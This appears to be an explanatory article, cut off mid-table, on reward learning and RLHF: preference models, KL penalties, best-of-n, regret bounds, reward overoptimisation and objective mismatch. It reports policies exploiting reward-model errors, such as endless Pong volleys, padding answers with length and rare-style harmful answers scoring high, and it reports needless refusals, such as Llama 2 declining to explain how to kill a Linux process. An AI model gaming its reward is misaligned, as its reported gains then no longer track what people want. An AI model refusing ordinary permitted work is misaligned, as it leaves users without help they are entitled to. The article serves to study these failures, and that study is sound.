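# Learning a reward, then a policy: how errors compound and how a learned reward can be evaluated

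## What are the two stages, and what passes between them?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns, by trial and error, to earn a high numerical score, called its reward. Traditionally a designer writes the reward as a formula, such as the points in a video game or the distance a simulated robot covers. For many tasks nobody knows how to write the formula. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that has to scramble an egg. Its reward would have to be a function of the robot's sensor readings, and it is not clear which function would work. A rough guess tends to produce a robot that scores well on the formula without scrambling the egg properly.

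Reward learning gets around this in two stages. First, people demonstrate or judge behaviour, and a model fits a reward function to what they did. Then a reinforcement learning algorithm trains a policy, the rule by which the program chooses its actions, to score well on the fitted function. When people supply judgements, the whole procedure is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). By 2023 it had become the central method for fine-tuning the leading language models, according to *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023).

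### The vocabulary, with a thermostat

A *state* is the situation at one moment. For a thermostat, it is the temperature of the room. An *action* is something the agent can do in that state, which here means turning the heater on or off. The *policy* maps each state to an action, or to a probability for each action. The *reward* is a number attached to a state and an action. For the thermostat, it could be minus the distance, in degrees, between the room's temperature and a target of 20°C.

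The *return* adds up the rewards along one run of behaviour. Usually a *discount factor* γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less:

$$R(\tau) = \sum_{t} \gamma^{t}\, R(s_t, a_t)$$

where τ is the run (a *trajectory*), and $s_t$ and $a_t$ are the state and action at step t. Let the room start at 17 degrees, let the heater add one degree per step, and set γ at 0.9. Over four steps, a policy that heats the room until it reaches 20 collects rewards of −3, −2, −1 and 0, for a return of −3 − 1.8 − 0.81 + 0 = −5.61. If the heater stays off and the room stays at 17, the return is about −10.3. Since rooms and policies can both behave randomly, the quantity to maximise is the *expected* return, the average over the runs that a policy would produce. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give the same definitions in full generality.

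The thermostat's formula leaves out the fuel bill and the resident who sleeps badly in a warm room. The *true reward* is the function that would score behaviour exactly as the people concerned want, and usually nobody has it. A *learned reward*, written r̂ below, is a function fitted to human data to stand in for the true reward. When a learned reward scores the outputs of a language model, practitioners call it a *reward model*.

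The same terms apply to language models, but there is only one step. The state is the user's prompt, the action is the whole answer, and the reward model gives the finished answer a single score. There are no later rewards to discount, so the return equals the reward.

### Stage one: from human data to a reward function

The older approach starts from demonstrations. In *inverse reinforcement learning*, an expert performs the task and an algorithm searches for a reward function under which the expert's behaviour is optimal. Many functions pass this test. A reward of zero everywhere makes every behaviour optimal, so the algorithm needs further assumptions to choose among the candidates. Kaufmann and colleagues list other difficulties: the method needs good demonstrations, a policy better than the demonstrator is hard to obtain, and people often don't act as they would want a machine to act.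 Learning from comparisons aims to recover the same hidden reward, as *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2019) points out, but it uses people's preferences instead of their performance.

A *preference comparison* is a judgement of which of two behaviours is better. In the experiments of Christiano and colleagues, contractors watched pairs of one- to two-second video clips of a simulated robot or an Atari game. They picked the better clip, called a tie, or declined to compare, taking three to five seconds on average. With a language model, the pair is normally two answers to the same prompt. Lambert notes in *Preference Data* that both answers may be wrong and the label is still informative, because it records only which one was better. Some labelling interfaces also record how much better, on a scale of up to eight points, but developers have commonly reduced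 these ratings to a win or loss before training.

Turning wins and losses into scores takes a model of how people choose. Nearly everyone uses the *Bradley–Terry model*, which dates from 1952 and works on the same principle as chess ratings. Each behaviour has a score, and the gap between two scores fixes the probability that a person prefers one to the other:

$$\hat{P}(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{\hat r(A)}}{e^{\hat r(A)} + e^{\hat r(B)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\hat r(A) - \hat r(B))}}$$

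For video clips, r̂(A) is the sum of the predicted rewards over the steps of clip A. If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the gap is 1 and the predicted chance that a person picks A is 1/(1 + e⁻¹), or 73%. A gap of 3 raises it to 95%, and equal scores give 50%.

The function r̂ is a neural network whose parameters start out more or less arbitrary. Training adjusts them so that the choices people actually made become as probable as possible. In practice this means minimising the *negative log-likelihood*,

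$$L(\hat r) = -\sum_{(w,\,l)} \log \hat{P}(w \succ l)$$

where each pair consists of a winner w and a loser l. In the example, if the labeller did pick A, the comparison adds −ln 0.73, about 0.31, to the loss. If the labeller picked B, it adds −ln 0.27, about 1.31, and the next update pushes the two scores towards each other. That push is 2.7 times as strong as the one that would have widened the gap after a correct prediction, so surprising labels move the network most.

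This loss depends only on the gaps between scores, so scores of 102 and 101 fit the data exactly as well as 2 and 1, and the zero point of a learned reward means nothing. Christiano and colleagues therefore rescaled their learned rewards to a mean of zero and a constant spread. Bradley–Terry allows for noisy choices but assumes mistakes become extremely rare as the gap grows, whereas a bored contractor can press the wrong key even on an easy pair. To account for this, Christiano and colleagues assumed that one choice in ten is random. This lowers the 73% in the example to 71% and caps the prediction at 95%, however wide the gap.

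The two-stage method also assumes that the scores that best explain people's choices lead to the same best policy as the true reward would. Kaufmann and colleagues describe this assumption as tacit. The loss does not enforce it, because the loss measures only how well r̂ predicts choices between the pairs in the dataset, while the second stage uses r̂ to train a policy.

### Stage two: from the reward function to a policy

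What the second stage receives is a function that takes in behaviour and returns a number. The labellers' reasons and hesitations do not come with it. For a language model the standard objective is

$$\max_{\pi}\;\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi(\cdot|x)}\big[\hat r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{start}}\big)$$

where x is a prompt, y an answer that the policy π writes to it, and π_start the model as it stood before this training. The first term is the expected learned reward. The second is the *KL penalty*, named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another. It is the average, over the new policy's own answers, of the logarithm of how much more likely the new policy is to give that answer than the old one was. Take an answer whose probability has gone from 1% to 20%. The ratio is 20, its logarithm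 is about 3, and with β at 0.1 the answer has to earn an extra 0.3 of learned reward to pay for the change.

The coefficient β therefore sets how strongly the learned reward influences the policy in the second stage. The best policy under this objective multiplies each answer's starting probability by $e^{\hat r/\beta}$ and rescales so that the probabilities add up to one. Suppose a prompt has two possible answers, equally likely at the start, with scores of 2 and 1. With β at 1, the best policy gives the first answer 73% of the time. With β at 0.1, the odds in favour of the first answer are about 22,000 to 1. At this lower β, a one-point difference that represented a mild preference among labellers in the first stage makes the policy almost certain to give the first answer. Little is lost if the difference reflects what people want, but if it is an error in r̂, the result is *regret*, the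 true return lost by using this policy instead of the best one available.

Christiano and colleagues used no penalty of this kind. Their agents began with random behaviour, so they had no starting policy worth staying close to.

Developers usually optimize the objective in one of two ways. The first, *policy-gradient* training, changes the policy itself. The model writes several answers to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the algorithm raises the probability of answers that score above a baseline and lowers the probability of those that score below it. If four answers score 1, 2, 2 and 3, and the baseline is their average, the update makes the answer that scored 3 more probable and the answer that scored 1 less probable, and leaves the other two roughly unchanged. Each answer moves the parameters in the direction $(\hat r(x,y) - b)\,\nabla \log \pi(y|x)$, where b is the baseline.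 In the full objective, the algorithm subtracts the KL penalty from the reward before this step. After thousands of updates, the policy can produce answers that the original model would almost never have written.

*Best-of-n* doesn't change the policy's parameters. The model draws n answers, the reward model scores them all, and the system returns the one with the highest score. The starting policy could have produced any answer the system returns, but rare answers that score highly become common. A kind of answer that turns up once in twenty draws has a 56% chance of appearing at least once among 16, and a 99% chance among 100. If the reward model scores it above the rest, the user has the same chance of seeing it. Increasing n therefore increases optimisation pressure, which β also controls, but the model has to generate n answers for every one used. Researchers like best-of-n for experiments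 because they can change n without retraining.

### Once through, or round and round

In the simplest schedule, each stage runs once. People label a batch of behaviour, the reward model trains on the labels, and its parameters are then frozen. The policy trains against the frozen model until someone stops the run, and nothing the policy does during training changes the reward model.

The two stages can also alternate. *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (2023) divides this loop into four phases. The current policy, which is random at first, produces trajectories, and a labeller compares segments of them. The reward function is then refitted to all the comparisons so far, and the policy trains on the new reward before the loop repeats. Christiano and colleagues ran these processes at the same time instead of in turn. In either arrangement, the second stage passes samples of the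 policy's behaviour back to the first. If the policy has found a trick that scores well but looks terrible, the trick appears in the next batch of clips and labellers can mark it down.

Christiano and colleagues tested how much this matters by collecting all the comparisons at the start of training, and the results were poor. In the video game Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and it settled into extremely long volleys that repeated the same sequence of moves. Human error cannot explain this result, because a program generated the labels from the game's real score. The labels covered the situations that an early policy gets into, but as the policy changed, it reached situations they did not cover.

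It is less certain how far this carries over to language models. A chatbot's training starts from a model that already writes competent prose, so the first batch of labels covers more relevant ground than random play in Pong does, and the KL penalty keeps the policy closer to that starting model. Still, Lambert reports that practitioners want comparisons of answers from the model in training, or a close relative of it, though he concedes that the need "is not well documented". A typical contract with a labelling company delivers weekly batches over about six weeks, and Meta collected the data for its Llama 2 model in 14 stages. Much of industrial practice is therefore a coarse version of the loop, with a few long rounds instead of thousands of short ones. Alternation also makes training the policy harder because the reward keeps changing, and Christiano and colleagues chose policy-gradient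 methods partly because they cope with such changes.

### Why learn a reward at all

The main reason to learn a reward from human judgments is that judging a behavior is easier than performing it. Christiano and colleagues taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips, landing upright each time, from 900 comparisons that took less than an hour. Hardly anyone could have demonstrated the movement by controlling the robot's joints, and it is unclear how to write a reward for it by hand, but anyone can tell which of two clips looks more like a backflip. Lambert makes the same point about text, where telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than writing a good one.

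The other reason for learning a reward is that deep reinforcement learning can need thousands of hours of experience, which is too much for people to grade. A reward function fitted to a small number of judgements can score all of it. In the 2017 experiments, people gave feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions, and on the simulated robotics tasks, training with 700 labels nearly matched training on the real reward. The fitted function can also score new behaviour or train another policy without more labelling. Kaufmann and colleagues count it as an advantage that researchers can evaluate the reward model in isolation. Methods that fit a policy directly to the comparisons have a simpler pipeline, but they don't produce a separate, explicit reward model.

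In 2026 developers use learned rewards alongside *verifiable rewards*, which come from a program that checks whether an answer is right. The program might compare a mathematical result with the known solution or run tests on a piece of code. Developers can then reward correct answers directly, without a first stage to fit a reward. They also use *rubrics*, lists of written criteria against which a language model grades an answer. Learned rewards remain useful where no such check exists, for instance in judging whether an explanation is clear or a refusal was warranted. Image generators such as Midjourney use them too, showing users several pictures and training on which one they pick. Learned and verifiable rewards overlap, since developers also turn checks into comparisons by pairing a correct answer with an incorrect one. Many teams now have AI models do the comparing, and Lambert writes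 that the balance between human and AI preference data in the latest models is unknown.

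## How does an error in the learned reward become a worse policy?

A learned reward can be accurate almost everywhere and still lead to a bad policy. Regret depends on how r̂ scores two policies, the best one available and the one training produces. A low average error on the labelled data does not guarantee accurate scores for either.

### Three sources of regret

Write J(π) for the expected true return of a policy π, and Ĵ(π) for its expected learned return. Let π* be the best policy under the true reward and π̂ the policy that comes out of the second stage. Adding and subtracting the learned returns of both policies splits the regret into three terms:

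$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi) = \underbrace{J(\pi^*)-\hat J(\pi^*)}_{\text{underrating of the best policy}} + \underbrace{\hat J(\pi^*)-\hat J(\hat\pi)}_{\text{optimisation shortfall}} + \underbrace{\hat J(\hat\pi)-J(\hat\pi)}_{\text{overrating of the policy obtained}}$$

This is an identity, so it holds for any learned reward and any training method. Underrating does harm when r̂ gives excellent behaviour a low score, because training then does little to push the policy towards that behaviour. The shortfall covers anything that stops the optimiser from maximising r̂, such as too few updates or a KL penalty. After full optimisation it can't be positive, because no policy then scores higher than π̂ under r̂. Overrating is the gap between the score r̂ gives π̂ and the true score of π̂.

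If every score rises by 10, overrating rises by 10, underrating falls by 10 and the regret stays the same. The regret should not depend on such a shift, because comparisons never fix the zero point of r̂. Only the difference between the errors on the two policies matters. A fully optimised policy can have large regret only if r̂ overrates it by much more than it overrates the best policy.

Optimisation tends to create this situation. When people collect comparisons, they choose outputs without knowing where r̂ will go wrong, so there is no particular reason for r̂ to overrate those outputs. The second stage makes high-scoring outputs more probable, whether the score is high because the output is good or because r̂ is wrong. Suppose 16 answers are equally good and the reward model scores each with a random error that averages zero and has a standard deviation of 0.1. The answer with the highest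 score is overrated by about 0.18 on average, or about 0.32 if there are 1,000 answers. Economists call this effect the winner's curse, because the winning bidder in an auction is often the one who most overestimated the prize.

In machine learning it goes by the name of *regressional Goodhart*, after Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give a formula for the simplest case. Let the learned score be the true reward X plus independent noise Z, both normally distributed, with the noise averaging zero. Among outputs with learned score x̂, the average true reward is

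$$\mathbb{E}[X \mid \hat x] = \mathbb{E}[X] + (\hat x - \mathbb{E}[X])\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X)+\mathrm{Var}(Z)}$$

If the variance of the noise is a quarter of the variance of the true reward, each extra point of learned score brings 0.8 points of true reward, and the other 0.2 is overestimation. Noise of this kind makes optimisation less effective, but the true reward keeps rising with the score however hard the policy is optimised. The true reward falls only if the errors are of a worse kind.

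### One wrong score in a thousand

Suppose a language model answers a prompt with one of 1,000 equally likely outputs, whose true rewards run in even steps from 0 to 1. The reward model scores 999 of them correctly but gives the worst one, whose true reward is 0, a score of 1.5.

A policy that fully optimises this reward model always gives the worst output, so its regret is 1, the largest possible, even though the model is very good by the usual standards. The 1,000 outputs form 499,500 pairs, and the model misranks only the 999 that contain the worst output, so its ranking accuracy is 99.8%. Its mean error is 1.5/1,000, or 0.0015. The overrating is 1.5, the shortfall is 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, and the underrating is zero because the best output has its correct score.

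Weaker optimisation is another matter. Best-of-16 returns the worst output only if that output turns up among the 16 draws, which happens 1.6% of the time. As n grows, the average true reward climbs, peaks near n = 31 and then collapses, while the average learned reward never stops rising:

| n | Chance of returning the worst output | Average learned reward | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
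| 1 | 0.1% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 16 | 1.6% | 0.95 | 0.93 |
| 31 | 3.1% | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| 100 | 9.5% | 1.04 | 0.90 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 1.32 | 0.37 |
| 5,000 | 99% | 1.50 | 0.01 |

A developer who could see only the learned reward would have no reason to stop at 31. *Overoptimisation* means that the learned reward keeps rising while the true reward stalls or falls.

A KL penalty produces the same pattern. With a penalty weight β of 1, the best policy under the penalised objective produces the worst output about 0.3% of the time and earns an average true reward of 0.58, not much better than the starting policy's 0.50. At β = 0.2, the worst output has a probability of about 6% and the average true reward is 0.76. At β = 0.1, that probability rises to about 60% and the average drops to 0.36. The drop comes from the exponential in the solution, which at β = 0.1 multiplies the starting probability of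 the worst output by e¹⁵ (about 3.3 million) and that of the best output by only e¹⁰ (about 22,000).

The error is where it can do the most damage. If the reward model had scored the worst output at 0.5, the mean error would have been a third as large and a fully optimised policy would have had no regret.

### How coverage multiplies error

The link between an error of 0.0015 on the data and an error of 1.5 on the policy is a ratio. For each output, divide the probability that the policy gives it by its frequency in the data. The overrating of the policy is then an average over the data, with each error weighted by this ratio:

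$$\hat J(\hat\pi) - J(\hat\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim D}\left[\frac{\hat\pi(y)}{D(y)}\,\big(\hat r(y) - r(y)\big)\right]$$

Here D is the *coverage distribution*, the distribution of situations used to fit or test r̂. In the example, the fully optimised policy gives the worst output 1,000 times as often as the data did, so the overrating is 1,000 × 0.0015 = 1.5. Best-of-16 raises that output's frequency just under sixteenfold, so the overrating is only 0.024. A *coverage condition* is an assumption that these frequency ratios stay below some limit. If the data never contained an output, the ratio has no limit, and a low error on the data guarantees nothing about r̂'s error on that output.

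Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, work with an average version of the ratio. They define the coverage coefficient of a policy π as

$$C^{\pi} = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{start}}(y)}\right]$$

and write ε² for the mean squared error of r̂ on the starting model's outputs. The average error on the policy's own outputs is then at most √(C^π ε²). In the thousand-output example ε² is 0.00225 and the coefficient of the fully optimised policy is 1,000, so the bound is √2.25, or 1.5, which is exactly the overrating. Huang and colleagues also prove a limit in the other direction. Whatever method a developer uses to pick answers with an imperfect reward model, there are cases in which it falls short of a good comparison policy by at least a quarter of √(C ε²), where C is the coefficient of that comparison policy. If the starting model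 seldom gives good answers, a small reward error is already expensive.

Their bound for best-of-n explains the hump in the table. Up to constants and logarithms, the regret is at most

$$R_{\max}\,\frac{C}{n} + \sqrt{n\,\varepsilon^2}$$

where R_max is the largest possible reward. The C/n part shrinks with n because more draws make it likelier that a good answer is among the candidates. The other part grows because more draws also reach further into the rare answers, where r̂ may be badly wrong. The best compromise leaves a regret that scales with ε^(2/3), not ε. For ε = 0.001 that is 0.01, ten times as large, and Huang and colleagues show that for best-of-n the slower rate is unavoidable in general. It disappears under a stricter coverage condition, which limits the largest ratio and not just the average.

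When behaviour runs over many steps the requirement becomes severe. Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025), in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, use the term *error-regret mismatch* for a reward model with low error on its data whose optimal policy nevertheless has large regret. They ask how small the error must be to rule this out for every possible reward model. With ε now standing for the mean absolute error as a share of the reward's range, it is enough that

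$$\varepsilon < \frac{1-\gamma}{\sqrt2}\cdot\frac{\mathrm{range}\,J}{\mathrm{range}\,R}\cdot \min_{s,a} D(s,a)\cdot L$$

where L is the regret one is willing to accept, as a share of the worst possible. The trouble is the minimum. The guarantee depends on the least covered combination of state and action, and if that makes up a millionth of the data, the error has to be below a millionth of the reward's range. The formula is not needlessly strict either: it is within a factor of √2 of the best possible.

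Lukas Fluri, in a summary of *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, illustrates the problem with a chatbot that should refuse to explain how to build a bomb. A harmful answer can come in endless styles, such as one with a cat emoji in place of every space. Some style will be so rare in the training data that the reward model can score it far too high with almost no increase in training error. More data cannot always fix this. If harmful answers come in 100 non-overlapping styles, at least one makes up 1% or less of the data. A reward model with an average error of 1% could be entirely wrong about that style.

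These results describe what could happen with the worst reward model consistent with a given error. Fluri points out that deep learning usually does better than the worst case. A network that has learned to penalise bomb recipes in English will probably penalise many of them in emoji too. It is an open question how much of the trouble seen in practice comes from these worst-case failures.

### Why a pessimistic reward can succeed where the best fit fails

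If the danger lies in outputs that the data hardly covers, an obvious remedy is to distrust high scores there. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, work out what this buys. They assume that the true reward is a weighted sum of d known features of the prompt and the answer, so the first stage only has to learn the weights θ*. They fit the weights to n Bradley–Terry comparisons by minimising the usual negative log-likelihood, a method known as *maximum likelihood*. With probability at least 1 − δ, the fitted weights satisfy

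$$\|\hat\theta - \theta^*\|_{\Sigma} \le C\sqrt{\frac{d + \log(1/\delta)}{n}}$$

where C here is a constant and Σ records how the two answers in each compared pair differed in their features. This looks reassuring, since the error shrinks as comparisons accumulate. But the subscript Σ means that the formula measures the error only along directions in which labellers compared answers. If no pair ever differed in whether the answer cites a source, the weight on citing sources could be anything, and the measured error would not change.

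Zhu and colleagues construct a problem with four possible actions in which the policy that takes the highest-scoring action loses at least 0.1 of true reward on average, for any number of comparisons above one. A simpler case shows how more data can fail to help. Labellers compare two equally good answers, A and B, many thousands of times, but compare C, which is one point worse, with B only once. Under Bradley–Terry, C has a 27% chance of winning that comparison. If it wins, raising C's score always raises the likelihood, because C appears in no other comparison. The fit therefore gives C the highest score the model allows, and the policy always picks it. The average regret is 0.27, however often the labellers compare A with B.

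Zhu and colleagues propose an alternative, *pessimistic* maximum likelihood, which starts from the same fit. It collects every set of weights close enough to the fitted one to satisfy the inequality above. It then computes each policy's expected reward under the least favourable weights in this collection and chooses the policy with the highest worst-case value. In effect, this subtracts a penalty from each policy's estimated value, and the penalty is larger the less well the comparisons cover what the policy does. In the example, one comparison leaves the score of C so uncertain that its worst-case value is far below those of A and B, so the chosen policy avoids C.

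The regret of the pessimistic policy shrinks in proportion to 1/√n if the data covers the best policy well, even if it covers nothing else. The three-term split explains why. As long as the true weights are in the collection, a worst-case value is never above the true one, so the overrating term cannot be positive. The shortfall can't be positive either, because the policy maximises the worst-case value. Only the underrating of the best policy remains, and it is small if labellers have compared behaviour like that policy's. *Pointwise or Pairwise* (2026) draws the same contrast for a broader family of reward models. Its guarantee for a greedy policy needs coverage of all the candidate policies that the family could lead to, while its guarantee for a pessimistic policy needs coverage of only the best one.

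For neural networks, nobody can compute the full collection of plausible weights, so practitioners use approximations. Zhu and colleagues regard the KL penalty as one, since it keeps the policy near outputs that the data covers. The approximation is rough because the penalty grows with the logarithm of the ratio between new and old probability, while the damage from an error grows with the ratio itself. For example, raising an output's probability from one in a million to 1% adds about 0.08 to the KL divergence. If r̂ mistakenly scores that output at 1,000, the average learned reward rises by 10 and the true reward hardly changes.

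Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, generalize this in terms of the *tails* of the error, meaning how quickly huge errors become rare. If they become rare quickly enough (light tails), loosening the KL penalty leads to ever higher true reward. If they don't (heavy tails), some policies reach arbitrarily high learned reward with no more true reward than the starting model. Kwa and colleagues searched for extreme scores in existing reward models and found results consistent with light tails. They warn that future sources of reward may have heavy tails, since these are common elsewhere.

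Huang and colleagues replace the KL divergence with the χ² divergence, which equals (C^π − 1)/2 and so penalises the average ratio directly. The resulting policy multiplies each answer's starting probability by a factor that grows linearly with r̂ rather than exponentially, and gives no probability to answers whose r̂ is below a cutoff. In the thousand-output example, a χ² penalty with weight 0.015 leaves the worst output with 4.5% of the probability and reaches an average true reward of 0.90, while no KL weight gets above about 0.76. Best-of-n does better than both at n = 31, reaching 0.94, but this requires knowing to stop there. Huang and colleagues' method, which applies the χ² penalty while sampling answers, has a guarantee that does not worsen as n grows, though its penalty weight still needs tuning. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems where a program can check the answers,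 best-of-n became more accurate and then less accurate as n increased, while the χ² method's accuracy held steady.

### The curves of 2022

Researchers had often seen overoptimisation in language models before 2022, but following it closely would have required an enormous number of human labels. Gao and colleagues, then at OpenAI, avoided this by treating one large reward model, the *gold reward model*, as if it were the true reward. Their method captures the gap between two models, but not any gap between the gold model and people. The gold model, which had 6 billion parameters, labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the higher-scoring answer as preferred. The researchers kept back a tenth of these comparisons for testing and used the rest to train smaller *proxy* reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter model from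 the GPT-3 family against each proxy, by best-of-n or by policy-gradient training, and tracked the gold score.

In both cases the gold score rose and then fell while the proxy score went on rising. Simple curves fitted the gold scores well. With d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, they are

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b\log d)$$

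where a and b are constants that depend on the proxy and on the method. The constant a sets how fast the gold score improves at first, and b how strongly overoptimisation pulls it back. For best-of-n the peak is at d = a/(2b), and the whole gain has gone by d = a/b. Since the KL divergence is d², a developer who goes four times as far in KL as the peak ends up with a model no better than the original. Gao and colleagues settled on the best-of-n curve using data up to n = 1,000 and then tested it at up to 60,000, where it still held.

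Larger proxies did better, and b fell smoothly as they grew. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than guessing. Four times as much data helped considerably, but going over the same data four times instead of once changed nothing. Two other results surprised the researchers. A policy of 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than the smaller one, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence, so the larger policy did not exploit the proxy faster. The KL penalty had the same effect as stopping training early. It did not raise the gold score reached at a given KL divergence from the initial policy, though Gao and colleagues cautioned that this could depend on their settings.

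Noise in the proxy can't fully explain the fall in the gold score, because with noise alone the gold score would have kept rising with the proxy score. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall to *extremal Goodhart*, in which the policy moves to outputs unlike those the proxy was trained on, where the relation between proxy and gold scores breaks down. In their example, longer answers were always better in the training data, so the proxy learns to reward length, and the policy keeps lengthening its answers well past the point where length helps.

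### What measurements since then have changed

The curve for reinforcement learning also fits some methods its inventors did not test. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fits it to methods that train no separate reward model, using win rates judged by GPT-4 in place of a gold score. The curve's error was half that of a quadratic in the KL divergence, but a quadratic in d did about as well as the curve, so the data do not show that the logarithm is needed.

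Gao and colleagues had no neat rule for how the curves depend on the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, supply one. In their theoretical model, the true rewards of possible answers follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and the best achievable gain over the starting policy is roughly

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(pM)\}}$$

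where K is the KL divergence that the policy may use, M the number of comparisons and p the share of answers relevant to a given prompt. Both parts of the minimum have an intuitive origin. Moving a policy by K can raise the average of a normally distributed reward by at most σ√(2K), which accounts for the square root that Gao and colleagues had observed. And M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, of which about 2pM are relevant to the prompt. Nobody has any information about the others, so the policy can do no better than pick the best of the 2pM, and the expected maximum of that many normal draws grows as the square root of a logarithm.

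To test the rule, Aouad and colleagues used a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. They varied the data from 600 to 300,000 comparisons and scored 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts. For each proxy they recorded the highest gold score that best-of-n reached at any n. For the smallest proxy, √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in this peak, log M 99.0%, √M 80% and M 57%. They could distinguish √(log M) from log M only with the larger proxies and noise-free labels. Either way, returns to data diminish very fast. If the gain were exactly proportional to √(log M), going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 would increase it by only 40%.

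Under the rule, the KL budget K should also grow in step with log(pM). A smaller budget misses possible gains, while a larger one risks overoptimisation. Doubling the data then justifies about 0.7 more units of KL divergence, or roughly a doubling of n in best-of-n. The rule can guide how much to increase the budget as data grows, but not where to stop, because Aouad and colleagues found each peak using the gold score, which a developer doesn't have. They list human preferences and actual policy training as future work.

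Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, trained policies against reward models, or judges, that are themselves language models. These judges read two stories and write down which is better, some after reasoning at length and some straight away. The researchers tracked the quality of the policies' stories with a 32-billion-parameter gold model trained on Reddit votes, and reported it as Elo ratings, the system used in chess. Overoptimisation occurred again. One policy with 4 billion parameters, trained against a reasoning judge of the same size, peaked at 803 points and fell to 501 by the end of the run. On the usual Elo scale, the policy at its peak would beat the final one about 85% of the time. An identical policy trained against a judge with no special training finished higher, at 542. Across eight matched set-ups, the average fall from peak to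 finish was 130 points with reasoning judges and 60 with judges that answered straight away.

Policy size mattered in these runs, unlike in Gao and colleagues' 2022 experiments. Against the same reasoning judge, policies with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters were still near their best when training ended after about 460 steps, while the 4-billion-parameter policy peaked around step 320 and the 8-billion-parameter policy around step 130. This pattern is consistent with stronger optimisers reaching a judge's mistakes sooner, though Raychev and colleagues say their data do not establish the mechanism. The two results may be compatible, because Gao and colleagues compared only two sizes and located the peak by KL divergence instead of training steps.

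Weakening the penalty that ties the policy to its starting point helped in the newer experiments. With a judge that answered straight away, cutting the penalty weight from 0.1 to 0.002 raised the peak gold rating from 357 to 1,122. Even the loosest of these runs had moved less than one unit of KL divergence from the start and may still have been on the rising part of the curve, so the result doesn't show that penalties are useless. Despite its high gold rating, the best-rated policy in one set-up began 94% of its stories with the same line, a defect that any reader would notice.

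### Objective mismatch

In ordinary practice, developers have no gold score. In the first stage, they measure how well r̂ predicts choices on held-out comparisons, on average. In the second, they track Ĵ(π̂), the learned reward of the current policy. When Ĵ(π̂) goes up, the policy may have improved or r̂ may be overrating it more, and developers can't determine which from these two measurements.

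Lambert and Calandra (2023), in *The Alignment Ceiling*, call this problem *objective mismatch*. The phrase comes from *model-based* reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns to predict how its surroundings respond and uses the predictions to plan. Researchers in that field train the predictive model to be accurate on average, but the agent needs it to be accurate in the situations that matter for its task. RLHF has the same flaw, with the further complication that the task has no true reward. Reward-model training, policy training and the evaluation of the finished model each have their own objective, and developers assume, without a calculation to show it, that progress on one means progress on the others.

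Lambert and Calandra examine the link between reward model and policy, and criticise the rule of thumb that a model is improving as long as its reward is rising. Teams with large models spend extra computation looking for stable runs in which the reward rises, but a reward function that is easy to increase doesn't necessarily track quality. On the link between reward model and evaluation, they note that reward models typically agreed with only 60–75% of held-out human choices, and that few people had studied the remaining disagreements. They list long-winded answers, hedging and needless refusals as symptoms. For instance, Llama 2's chat model declined to explain how to "kill" a Linux process, which means stopping a program.

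*The Alignment Ceiling* is a position paper without experiments. A needless refusal can also come from labellers who preferred caution, in which case the reward model has learned its data correctly and the error comes from an earlier stage. Lambert and Calandra think the connection between policy training and evaluation contributes least to the mismatch but is where the mismatch is easiest to see. A developer can plot the reward-model score against an independent evaluation during training and look for the point where the two diverge.

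## Why is there usually no true reward to check against?

An independent evaluation helps only if it is more accurate than the reward model. The ideal check would be the true reward, but developers seldom have it, because they learn a reward when nobody can write one down. If they had the true reward, they could train the policy on it and skip learning one. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, point out that even fitting a peg into a hole, judged from camera images, usually requires a learned reward, and that people may be unable to say what they want from a system that interacts with them. Casper and colleagues conclude that evaluating a reward model directly is impossible in most cases.

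A second obstacle is that many different reward functions fit the same data perfectly, so even unlimited data from tireless labellers couldn't single out the true one. The true reward is therefore only *partially identifiable*. This ambiguity is harmless only when the candidate rewards lead to the same behaviour.

### Different numbers, same behaviour

*Potential shaping* changes the values of a reward without changing which policies are optimal. It takes any function Φ that assigns a number, the potential, to each state, and produces a new reward

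$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

where s' is the state that follows s. Take the thermostat again, with a reward of minus the distance from 20 degrees, a discount factor of 0.9 and a run that never ends. Let Φ be 10 at 17 degrees, 20 at 18, 30 at 19 and 40 at 20. The first step of heating, from 17 to 18, used to earn −3 and now earns −3 + 0.9 × 20 − 10 = 5.

| Policy | Original rewards | Return | Shaped rewards | Shaped return |
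|---|---|---|---|---|
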